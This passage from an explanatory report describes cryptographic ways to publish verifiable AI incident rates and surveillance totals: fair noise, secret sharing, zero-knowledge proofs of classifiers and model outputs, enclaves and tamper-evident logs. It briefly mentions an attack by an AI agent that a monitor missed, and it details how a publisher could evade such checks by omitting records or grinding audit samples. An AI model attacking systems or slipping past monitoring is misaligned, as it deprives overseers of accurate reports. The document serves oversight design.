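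The publisher can't rig the noise because it had to commit to its secret coins before seeing the public ones. Even if it committed to all zeros, the public coins would turn about half of them, at random, into 1s. The checker can't work out the noise because it never sees the secret coins. Readers subtract half the number of coins from the published total, since on average half come up 1.

Biswas and Cormode timed the method on a count over a million records with 262,144 coins. On an ordinary Apple computer, creating the proofs took 6.6 seconds, checking them took 6.7 seconds and generating the public coins took 5 seconds. The total was about 19 seconds, excluding the time to send data between the two parties. Halving epsilon requires four times as many coins, and the time grows in proportion to the number of coins.

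The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for the agency. Noise from 262,144 coins has a standard deviation of 256, far larger than a count of 36. By the paper's formula, protecting a single run with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million would take about 1,450 coins. The noise would stay within about 37 events 95% of the time, compared with 3 for Laplace noise. The formula is cautious, and a tighter calculation would allow fewer coins, but as it stands, the method suits counts in the thousands much better than the agency's 36.

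The publisher could still stop the process after computing the total but before releasing it, then start again, hoping for a better result. The checker would notice, so the rules should treat an abandoned attempt as a public event rather than a technical fault. The checker must also be independent, because a publisher that knew the public coins in advance could choose its secret ones to match. Biswas and Cormode proved that with any such method, either a publisher with unlimited computing power could cheat or a checker with unlimited computing power could uncover the secret.

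Later researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of figures and noise. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) applies it to medians, with proofs that take minutes to create for up to 7,000 records and less than a second to check. Kwon also reports that others have extended it to Laplace noise, which is the more useful advance for an agency with small counts.

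*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) covers systems where each person adds noise to their own answer before sending it. The person and the server both supply randomness, so the person can't bias the answer and the server can't remove the noise.

In *PAC to the Future*, Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) prove that a publisher added the right noise under a different definition of privacy, PAC privacy, which limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing the secret data. They argue that PAC privacy often needs less noise than differential privacy, especially for small datasets. But its guarantee assumes that the data were drawn at random from a known distribution, and it is hard to say what that would mean for 12 particular programmes.

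A proof of fair noise does not show that the records are true or complete. In the single-publisher version, the publisher decides which records to include, so the agency could omit the worst programme and then prove that it had added fair noise to the remaining 22 events. Kwon avoids this problem by assuming that everyone who supplies data is honest. Munilla Garrido and colleagues have a better solution for opinion polls, in which respondents can prove that an answer, such as their age, comes from a government-signed identity card. The agency could do something similar if an independent logging system signed each record as the agent acted, before any programme manager could change it.

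## Totalling figures held by several secret keepers

The invented agency can add up its 36 events because one office can see all 12 programmes. Sometimes no such office exists. Rival AI developers don't want to show each other their incident counts, and the defence ministries of two countries may not trust the same auditor. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a joint total anyway.

### Adding numbers without showing them

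The simplest method is **additive secret sharing**. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 incidents. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum, so that 104 becomes 4. Each developer splits its number into three shares, choosing two at random and the third so that all three add up to its number. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other developers.

| Developer | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Last two digits of the sum |
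|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 85 | 58 | 04 |
| B | 17 | 40 | 52 | 09 |
| C | 93 | 26 | 83 | 02 |
| Published | 71 | 51 | 93 | 15 |

Each developer adds the shares it holds and publishes the result. The three results add up to 215, and the last two digits give the total, 15. A has seen only one of B's shares, 17, which would have been equally likely whether B had had no incidents or 99. The developers must choose a limit larger than any possible total, because with two digits a total of 115 would also come out as 15.

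Secret keepers can leave the adding to others. In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), many phones or cars send shares of their values to a few servers, which compute the total. The individual values stay private as long as at least one server is honest. More elaborate protocols can multiply and compare hidden numbers, so a group could also find out how many members had a rate above some limit.

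The method does not hide what people can work out from the total. Developer A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C had 11 incidents together. If A and C share their figures, they can work out B's 9. If the total were zero, everyone would know that no developer had any incidents. People could make the same deductions if a trusted accountant had added the figures and revealed only the total, so better cryptography can't prevent them.

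The method also can't ensure that participants report true figures. In the simple version, one participant can ruin the total by sending random numbers. Prio prevents this by requiring participants to prove that each hidden value is within an allowed range, and the servers check the proof without seeing the value. A car can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h if the allowed maximum is 200, but it can still report 50 when it was doing 90. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, the check took each server cluster less than 2 milliseconds per response.

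A false low number will pass any reasonable range check, and it gives the developer that lied an advantage. If A reports 0 instead of 4, the group publishes a total of 11, and only A knows to add 4 to get the true total.

### Pay in Boston and cyber losses at MIT

Organisations have used these methods on real confidential data. Employers in Boston had pledged to help close the gender pay gap but were reluctant to share their payroll data. Researchers at Boston University built a web tool for the Boston Women's Workforce Council that disguised each employer's figures with random numbers. The university's server held the disguised figures and the council held the means of removing the disguise from the total, so neither could read an individual employer's data unless they colluded.

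For the council's 2016 report, 69 employers contributed data on about 112,600 employees, and women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned. The next year, 114 employers contributed data on about 167,000 employees, and the figure was 76 cents. At least 45 of those employers were new, so the pay gap could have appeared to widen without changing at any company. The council would have needed a separate total for employers that took part in both years to tell whether the new employers caused the change.

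A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is closer to the problem AI developers face, because it collected data on security failures, which companies dislike admitting. In 2020 its researchers reported a pilot of a system called SCRAM with six large companies. The companies encrypted their answers, the software calculated the results without decrypting them, and the companies had to cooperate to unlock the final figures. The companies compared their use of 171 security measures and pooled their losses from 49 incidents. The costliest failures included not stopping malware and managing security logs poorly. Six companies are too few to represent an industry, but the pilot showed that firms will pool embarrassing data if nobody else can read their share.

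### Sealed surveillance orders

American judges can order technology companies to hand over a user's data in a criminal investigation. They often seal these orders so that the suspect won't find out, and many then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance was taking place, and proposed that courts publish a cover sheet with a few basic facts about each order.

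Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic system that reveals less about each order and proves more. It uses a public ledger, a log that participants can add to but can't edit or delete. Each case produces three entries:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires. After that date, anyone can ask for the order and check that it matches the commitment.
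2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

These links would make some abuses much harder. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor for forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With the ledger, a company that received a forged order could have seen that no judge had posted a matching commitment.

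The courts also compute national totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google in six months. A calculation shared equally among all of the roughly 900 federal judges is slow and stalls if one goes offline. Frankle and colleagues therefore follow the structure of the court system. Each judge splits a figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, which compute the total. A judge's figure stays private as long as at least one of these courts keeps its shares secret.

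Computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes when every judge took part equally, while using the appeals courts brought the time for 1,000 judges to less than 20 seconds. Questions about thresholds, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took much longer to answer, up to tens of minutes in the larger tests. The proofs took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to create and at most about a third of a second to check.

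These times come from a simulation on one computer with random data, and the 20 seconds leaves out the time judges would need to send their shares. A real system would be slower. But courts and companies publish such figures only once or twice a year, so a calculation that took all night would be acceptable.

Missing entries are a harder problem than speed. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that a match between the log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". They rely partly on participants to report each other. If an agency posts one request and sends the company a different one, the company can tell the judge. But if the agency and the company collude, they could post nothing or post consistent lies. The last safeguard is a trial, where the judge can ask whether the ledger has entries for the evidence. Records of classified AI agents would rarely reach a courtroom,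 so a ledger for them would need some other outsider to make that check.

Even a commitment can reveal information. In a district with little crime, a new entry under a local judge's name might alert a gang that the police were watching it. The judge could instead sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts. An agency with a secret programme could similarly sign entries on behalf of all 12 programmes so that the ledger didn't show which were active.

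### The estimate that agencies refused to give

ODNI publishes how many times agencies search Section 702 data for Americans, but not how many Americans' communications they collect. Congress has wanted the second number since before Section 702 became law. Early drafts of the law would have required regular estimates of it, until the Bush administration said they were impossible. Two senators asked again in 2011 and were told the same thing.

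The government's reasons for not providing an estimate changed over time. It first argued that making one would itself violate Americans' privacy (Goitein, 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). The Obama administration later agreed to provide an estimate in early 2017. That March, the NSA's deputy director, Rick Ledgett, answered "yes" when a reporter asked whether it would arrive that year (Fortune, 2017). In June, the new Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, called an estimate "infeasible" because analysts would have to investigate who each person was. He added that the agencies would welcome advice on an acceptable way to make one.

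Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, proposed a way to estimate incidental collection without analysts having to look anyone up. The agencies have the email addresses that appear in the messages they collected, but often don't know where the users live. Email companies know roughly where their users are, but not whose messages the agencies have. The agencies can't share their list because it is classified, and privacy law generally prevents the companies from sharing theirs.

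The method compares the lists without revealing them:

1. The agency scrambles each address with a secret key and puts it in a slot of a large table, along with an encrypted count of the messages collected. It fills the empty slots with random values.
2. Each company takes a turn. For every address on its list of users in the United States, it puts a cryptographic lock on the matching slot. The agency can open the lock only if the slot contains that address, and the company can't tell whether it does.
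3. The last company disguises the contents again and shuffles the slots, so the agency can't trace them back to particular addresses.
4. The agency tries every slot. The number it can open is the number of addresses used by people in the United States. It adds up the encrypted message counts from those slots, and all the participants together decrypt only the total.

Suppose the agency has three addresses, with 3, 10 and 1 messages, and the companies know that the first and third belong to people in the United States. The agency would learn that there were two such addresses and four messages. With a list this short, it could also work out which two, since only 3 and 1 add up to 4. A dishonest agency could do the same with a longer list by entering false counts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each possible total matched only one combination of addresses. Kulshrestha and Mayer recognise this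 risk, and note that hiding addresses in the counts would break privacy law and that adding noise to the total would make the risk smaller.

A test of the method used one agency and three companies, each with a list of about 4.2 million random entries. The four steps together took roughly 24 minutes on a computer with 128 processor cores. The method missed about 8% of the matches because different addresses sometimes landed in the same slot, and doubling the number of slots per address cut this to about 4%. These errors can only make the estimate too low.

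Real lists would be much longer, perhaps billions of addresses for the largest companies. The running time grows in proportion to the table's size, so lists of a billion addresses would take about four days on the same computer. Four days is reasonable for an annual figure, and the participants could divide the work among many machines.

The result would still be a rough estimate. It counts addresses instead of people, leaves out Americans abroad, and depends on the companies' location data being right. It also relies on the agency to enter every address it has, although ODNI's existing figures depend on honest counting too.

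There is no public sign that any agency has adopted the method. Kulshrestha and Mayer developed it after consulting former senior intelligence officials, but no part of the US government endorsed it. They expected agencies to hesitate without clear instructions from Congress, and companies to worry about lawsuits, so they recommended a pilot programme required by law. Restore the Fourth's *The NSA Promised a Public Estimate of Section 702 Surveillance* describes a later campaign in which civil society groups urged the agencies to produce the estimate using the 2022 method. In January 2026 Goitein told the Senate that the government had still refused requests for even a rough figure.

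Congress has a clear opportunity to require a pilot because the government wants it to restore Section 702. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, and collection continues only because a court had approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). After fifteen years of requests, the main obstacle no longer seems to be technical.

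### An incident rate for the AI industry

AI developers could use the same kind of addition to publish an industry-wide rate of unauthorised actions. They would total the events and the runs separately, then divide events by runs. Each company could privately compare its own rate with the average, and none would have to be the first to publish a bad number. Government agencies could join on the same terms.

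The arithmetic would take seconds. The difficulties come from having few participants, inconsistent definitions and false inputs.

**Few participants.** Suppose five developers together had 70 events in 10 million runs, and one of them had 10 events in 4 million. That developer can subtract its own figures and learn that its rivals together had 60 events in 6 million runs, a rate four times its own, which it could use to win customers. Publishing only the combined rate of 0.7 per 100,000 would make the subtraction harder, but a developer with a good estimate of its rivals' usage could still closely estimate their combined rate.

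Adding noise doesn't help much with so few members, for the same reason it was a poor fit for the agency's 12 programmes. The group would do better to recruit more members, such as cloud providers and large businesses that run AI agents, taking care not to count the same runs twice.

The group can also have the protocol check, before it releases anything, that at least eight members contributed and that none of them accounted for more than a third of the events. If the check failed, the members would learn only that it had failed. They should also admit new members several at a time, because subtracting the old total from the new one would expose the figures of a member that joined alone.

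**Differing definitions.** The protocol adds whatever numbers it receives, even if they count different things. The invented agency could report 9 harmful actions, 36 completed actions or 120 attempts. If three identical agencies each chose a different definition, their pooled rate would be 165 events in 1.2 million runs, or 13.75 per 100,000, which isn't the correct rate under any of the three definitions. Someone running an ordinary survey would probably notice that one answer was 13 times another, but under this protocol nobody sees the individual answers.

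The members therefore need to agree on a written definition first and test whether they apply it consistently. Each member's reviewers could classify the same 50 invented cases, and the group could publish how often the reviewers agreed without revealing anything about real incidents. Members should also compute separate totals for attempts, completed actions and harmful actions, so that a disagreement about harm doesn't affect the other two totals.

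A developer and its customer can also both record the same incident. If they use the same reference number for it, they could use a method like Kulshrestha and Mayer's to count the overlap without showing each other their lists.

Developers in the group may submit false figures, because every member benefits if the industry looks safe and the others are unlikely to catch one that reports too few events. Range checks can stop absurdly high numbers but not a false zero. Each member could commit to its figures and the underlying records before the calculation, so that an auditor could later pick a member at random and check them. Audits will deter lying only if members that lie face a real penalty, such as a fine or public expulsion from the group.

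Comparing records held by different organisations would catch some omissions without an audit. Suppose the invented agency uses a model that runs on its supplier's servers. The agency reports 400,000 runs, but the supplier has logged 430,000. Matching the two lists privately would show that 30,000 runs were missing from the agency's count, without giving the supplier any details of the work. The check would be impossible if the model ran on the agency's own isolated network, as many classified systems do, and it would fail if the supplier helped hide the runs.

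The invented agency should be careful about using secret sharing among its own programmes. It would hide the programme with 14 events from the other 11, but also from the senior officials who ought to ask what went wrong there. If one person may lawfully see all 12 counts, they can add them in a spreadsheet and ask about any that look odd. Secure multiparty computation is worth the trouble mainly when the participants can't agree on anyone to trust with all their numbers.

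## Proving the calculation without showing the data

In the invented example, outsiders have to trust the agency that its 12 programmes' counts add up to 36. A zero-knowledge proof of that total would probably take seconds to make. Proving that the labels in the records are right is far harder, and sometimes impossible.

### What the proof guarantees

A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties. **Completeness** means that an honest publisher with a true statement can get a checker to accept it. **Soundness** means that a publisher with a false statement has almost no chance of doing so. **Zero knowledge** means that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

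An agency that left out a whole programme could still produce a proof with all three properties, because completeness in this sense does not require the records to be complete.

The formal test for zero knowledge is whether someone without the secret records could fake a conversation with the checker that looks just like a real one. If so, a real conversation can't contain anything useful about the records. The fake would not fool a live checker, because the faker relies on an advantage that a real publisher lacks, such as rewinding the checker and trying again.

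A published figure has many readers, and the agency can't answer each one's questions separately. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes the usual solution. The agency hashes everything in its proof so far to generate the questions that a checker would otherwise ask at random. This stops the agency from picking easy questions and produces a file that anyone can check at any time.

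### Committing to the log

The agency first has to commit to a fixed version of its records, which it can do with a hash tree. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same output.

1. The agency writes a short entry for each run, containing a serial number, the date, a label (1 if the run contained an unauthorised action, 0 if not), a hash of the full log and a long random number.
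2. It hashes each entry.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This is called the root.

The agency publishes the root as its commitment. If it later changed a single label, the data would no longer match the published root. The random numbers keep the entries secret, because without them an outsider could guess what an entry contained, hash the guess and see whether the hashes matched.

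The tree also lets the agency reveal one entry without revealing the others. The agency shows the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recalculates the root from them. With 400,000 entries, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, this takes 19 hashes, or about 600 bytes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes the same technique for showing that one batch of training data belongs to a dataset that a developer has committed to.

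### Proving that 36 entries carry the label

The agency writes a program that rebuilds the tree from the secret entries, checks that its root matches the published one, and checks that the labels add up to 36. The proof shows that the agency has a set of entries that passes these checks. The public sees only the root, the number of entries and the total.

Proof software converts the program into additions and multiplications on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent proof system that uses the prime 2,130,706,433, where 2,130,706,419 behaves exactly like −14. An agency could commit fraud by adding one fake entry with this number as its label, which would lower its total from 36 to 22. To prevent this, the program must also check that each label b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do.

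A checker who looked at a few of the 400,000 rows would almost certainly miss one bad label. The proof therefore encodes all the rows as points on one curve, the graph of a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so one false row changes the curve almost everywhere. The checker tests the curve at a few random points, chosen from a range so large that a false curve has almost no chance of passing. Solberg puts the soundness error of *Sable*, the chance that a false proof passes, at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the publisher mixes in random values so that the tested points reveal nothing about the rows.

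The proof needs little computation. The tree needs roughly a million hashes, and Solberg's graphics processor proves one step of a common hash function in 2.8 microseconds, so proving them all would take about 3 seconds. This estimate leaves out some of the work, and Solberg's system isn't zero-knowledge, but even a proof that took a hundred times longer would be practical for an annual figure.

With little extra effort, the agency could prove that the serial numbers run from 1 to 400,000 without gaps or repeats, and that every date falls in the right year. It could also prove that the total lies within a published band or, as Biswas and Cormode showed, that it added noise fairly. But the program uses the labels as given, so the proof would not show that they are correct.

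### Proving a test score

Proving how a model performed on a test takes much more work, because the proof has to cover the model's calculations. The publisher commits to the model's weights and proves that running those weights on the test questions produced the stated score. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable testing, and distinguishes it from proving a single output or a whole training run.

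In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues built an early general tool for proving a private model's score. It accepted any model saved in a common file format, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest model it handled had 250,000 parameters. Today's language models are more than a hundred thousand times larger.

ZkAudit, introduced in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers training. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the hidden data and weights, such as a count of the training documents that contain a certain phrase, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it does not protect against tampering with the data before training. Proving training is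 also orders of magnitude more complex than proving outputs, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) publish the test problems, and each developer proves that its model's answers are correct without revealing them, so later models can't learn the answers from the internet. The problems are logical puzzles and a number problem used in cryptography, which are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues report that making and checking the proofs was practical, and that the scores separated stronger models from weaker ones. However, the proofs cover only the answers, not the model's calculations, so a developer could use another program to solve the puzzles. The approach also needs questions with answers that a short calculation can check, and such a calculation can rarely determine whether an agent exceeded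 its permissions.

### What it costs to prove a language model's output

The computation needed to prove a language model's calculations fell sharply in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported tests in which an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an output from Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. As late as April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) said such proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

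In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a reply. Solberg published *Sable* the same month. The table combines figures from Solberg, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

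| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | about 44 tokens a second, for a text of 4,096 |
| Proving compared with running the model | about 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
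| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured against a fast commercial-style set-up and Solberg against a purpose-built one. Still, proving a multiple-choice safety test now takes little compute. FlashProve would need about two and a half hours on one GPU for 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each. By default it proves only the next token after the text, which is enough for an answer of A, B, C or D. A test in which an agent works through hundreds of steps would not fit within 1,024 tokens.

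Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, so their results can change slightly with the hardware and the order of the sums, and there is no single exact answer to prove. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

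A gap that size hardly matters for an exam score, but it equals 1,700 answers per 100,000, far more than the agency's incident rate of 9 per 100,000 runs. The whole-number version may therefore not produce a rare failure at the same rate as the model in use.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects to FlashProve mainly because of this mismatch. Song's alternative records the normal model's calculations and proves a random sample of them, allowing for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Song has so far demonstrated the method mainly on small models, and a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds.

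*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs even less computation. The party running the model commits to all of its intermediate results, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then opens a random path through them for the checker. The checker sees the weights and values along that path, so the method suits owners who can accept revealing part of their model.

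A bug in the checking program could also make it accept a false proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Even a sound proof shows only that the committed model got the score. The developer might have trained that model on the test questions, or might serve customers a different model. FlashProve could help with the second problem by letting a developer prove that customers' replies come from the committed weights.

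### Proving that a classifier labelled every record

The agency could label its logs with a language model and prove each label. Suppose a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B reads all 400,000 logs, and each log fits in 4,096 tokens. Solberg puts one such proof at 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds. All 400,000 proofs would cost about $25,600 and take 428 days on one GPU, or about 11 days on 40. They would take up about 56 terabytes, although Solberg plans to compress them by proving that the checking program accepts them.

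The agency could afford this, but secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Solberg's proofs reveal fragments of the calculation, so only someone cleared to read the logs could check the proofs. They would also expose the classifier, because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and the agency would need 400,000. FlashProve hides the weights, but it is designed for a user who already has the prompt and the reply, and in the agency's case the prompt is a classified log. It is mathematically possible for a proof to hide the log as well, but neither system does so as built.

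The whole-number version is less of a problem here than in a test of the agency's agents, because the agency can use it as the official classifier. The proof then covers the exact software that assigned the labels.

A proof that a figure was calculated correctly does not show that the labels behind it are right. For example, one piece of monitoring software would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5, and a proof would have confirmed only that the software labelled the attack as harmless.

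### When people decide the labels

The agency's 36 cases depend on reviewers' opinions of what the agents' permissions allowed, and a program can't recalculate those opinions inside a proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no method can prove, in zero knowledge, every result that relies on an outside judgment, but that one can if whoever makes the judgments signs each answer.

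An oracle here is any outside source of answers, such as a doctor, a laboratory or a website, that both the publisher and the checker can question. The publisher claims that a known calculation gives a certain result when run on its secret data and the oracle's answers.

For example, a company that has designed a drug molecule with AI may want to convince a partner that the molecule passes a set of laboratory tests without revealing the molecule's structure. The partner could repeat the tests, but would need a sample, and could work out the structure from that.

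To prove their theorem, Chiesa and colleagues use a table with one row for each of 2ᵐ possible molecules and one column for each of m tests. A separate coin toss decides whether each molecule passes each test, so a given molecule has a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of passing them all. When m is large, nobody could find a successful molecule by trial and error, and there is about a 37% chance that none exists.

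Now suppose someone had invented a method that convinced the partner and kept the molecule secret. A dishonest company could attack it when no molecule passes every test:

1. It picks a molecule at random.
2. It runs the software that an honest company would use, but intercepts the software's questions to the laboratory. Whenever the software asks about the chosen molecule, the company reports a pass.
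3. The software can't detect the trick, so it sends the partner exactly the messages that an honest company would send about a molecule that had really passed.

The partner has to accept the honest company and reject the dishonest one, although both send the same messages. The two situations differ only in the real laboratory's answers about that one molecule. The partner must therefore ask the laboratory about it, which requires knowing its structure, so any method that catches the dishonest company also reveals the honest company's secret.

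The result holds even if the checker is allowed to work for much longer than the original calculation took. It also holds if the method is allowed to leak part of the secret, as long as the checker can't recover a whole working molecule.

Debate, in which an opponent argues against the publisher before a judge, doesn't help. If the opponent knows the secret, a dishonest one can leak it. If the opponent doesn't know it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the partner.

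The theorem rules out a general method that would work for judgments about any subject, but it does not rule out every proof that involves judgment. It assumes that test results are independent and random, whereas similar molecules often behave alike, and some checks may have structure that a proof can use.

Signed answers remove the obstacle. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If the laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers, the partner no longer has to ask the laboratory anything. The company keeps the questions, answers and signatures secret, and proves in zero knowledge that it has a full set of them, that every signature is valid, and that the calculation gives the claimed result. This is now an ordinary calculation, so it can be proved with standard methods that need only a secure hash function,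 and the proof is quick to check.

Each of the agency's reviewers would sign a hash of the log along with the label. The agency would then prove that all 400,000 labels have valid signatures from approved keys and that 36 of the labels are 1. The logs and the reviewers' names would stay secret. This suits the agency well, because the public could never have questioned the reviewers about classified logs.

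People can't read 400,000 logs, so software would have to clear most of them and sign its own labels. Checking 400,000 signatures inside a proof would be slow, so each reviewer could put a day's labels into a hash tree and sign the root instead of each label.

Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer gives genuine answers and keeps the key safe. If the agency's own staff hold the keys, their signatures add little, because a manager who could order a false label could also order a signature. The signatures would be stronger evidence if outsiders, such as cleared auditors, held the keys.

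Reviewers can also disagree with one another, whereas the oracle in the theorem always gives the same answer to the same question. The agency could show a doubtful case to five reviewers and keep only the signature of the one who cleared it. To prevent this, it could assign reviewers by lot and have them number their signatures, so that a discarded signature leaves a gap in the numbering.

### Secure enclaves

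A secure enclave can show that a known program did the labelling at a small fraction of the cost of a proof. The process, called remote attestation, works like this:

1. The agency publishes the labelling program, or shows it to people whom readers trust.
2. The processor loads the program into a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change, and hashes what it loaded.
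3. The program reads the logs, labels them, counts the unauthorised actions and calculates the root of the hash tree.
4. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash, the root and the total, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
5. Outsiders check the signature against the maker's certificate, and compare the hash with that of the program they know.

Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown from an enclave as low and the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high. In an enclave, the agency could run a full-sized classifier on logs of any length it can process, without making a whole-number version of the classifier.

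Researchers have tried this on AI audits. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes "attestable audits", which run safety tests inside an enclave. Outsiders can confirm which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results, without having to trust the auditor's staff or computers.

Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust the chip. Song points out that attestation depends on the chip maker's master keys and built-in software, and on the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Researchers have broken enclaves in all these ways over the years, and have extracted signing keys from some processors. An attacker who can see into the enclave could read the logs. An attacker with a signing key is a worse threat to a safety figure, because they can sign a false statement that the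 approved program ran and found no unauthorised actions.

Enclaves mainly protect a customer's data from the company that runs the computer. Here the agency that might cheat would also own the computer, so it would have unlimited time alone with the hardware. Chip makers often don't promise to stop attacks by someone with physical access. An enclave is therefore better at protecting the logs from outsiders than at protecting the public from cheating by the agency. The agency could make cheating harder by running the same count on chips from two makers, or by letting an outside body keep the machine in a secure room.

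A flaw can also cast doubt on old figures. Even if the maker fixes it and cancels the affected keys, readers can't tell whether someone had already exploited it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see another drawback for agreements between countries, since a handful of companies make the chips and a government may not trust a rival's suppliers.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only the cryptography, proofs of samples for a constant stream of results, and enclaves where everyone trusts the hardware. The agency could use an enclave to label the logs and a zero-knowledge proof to prove the total of the signed labels.

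### False and missing records

A dishonest agency can cheat without breaking the cryptography. It can change a label from 1 to 0 before committing to it, leave out a programme, or prepare two hash trees and publish the root of the more favourable one. Similarly, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer that produces all the evidence about its AI training can invent a consistent record of work that never happened.

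**Signing at the source** makes records harder to change later. A separate device or program signs and numbers each record as the agent acts, using a key that the programme's manager can't reach. If the manager edited or deleted a record, that would invalidate a signature or leave a gap in the numbering. The manager could still switch the logger off before a sensitive run, or let the agent act through a system that the logger doesn't cover. And if the logger records only the agent's own account of what it did, it will sign that account even if it is false.

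**Append-only logs** stop the agency from changing or removing old records, such as an embarrassing run from months earlier. At the end of each day, the agency adds the new records to the tree and sends the root to several outsiders, along with a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. The outsiders should compare roots to check that they all received the same one. Frankle and colleagues designed a similar ledger for sealed court orders. The agency can fill each day's tree to a fixed size with blank entries to hide how busy its agents were.

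Neither method reveals an action that nobody recorded. Finding one requires someone else to observe the activity independently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that an auditor attach a recording device to the network between a developer's computers, then compare its records with the developer's commitments. A similar device at the edge of the agency's network could count the agents' outgoing connections to check whether the log included them all. It would miss anything an agent did inside a single machine.

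*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also relies on network recordings. Devices first capture the evidence and commit to it, and inspectors later examine a random sample on isolated computers. MIRI considers zero-knowledge proofs a possible replacement for these inspections once the technology matures.

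**Random checks** need fairly few entries. Suppose 1% of the agency's entries are false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen entries are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so checking 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The agency reveals only those 300 to a cleared reviewer. The 95% figure assumes the reviewer recognises every false entry. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one falls to 78%.

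The agency must not be able to influence the sample. If it used its own root to calculate which 300 entries to check, it could change one of the random numbers in the tree, get a new root and a new sample, and repeat until the sample missed every false entry. With a 4.9% chance per attempt, that would take about 20 attempts, or a few seconds of computing. ZkAudit avoids this by using a public source of random numbers with verified timestamps. The agency could consult such a source after publishing its root.

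Song instead assumes that a cheat can try 2⁶⁴ times and requires enough checks to make success extremely unlikely even then. By that standard, the agency would need about 7,200 checks, rather than 300, to catch a falsification rate of 1%.

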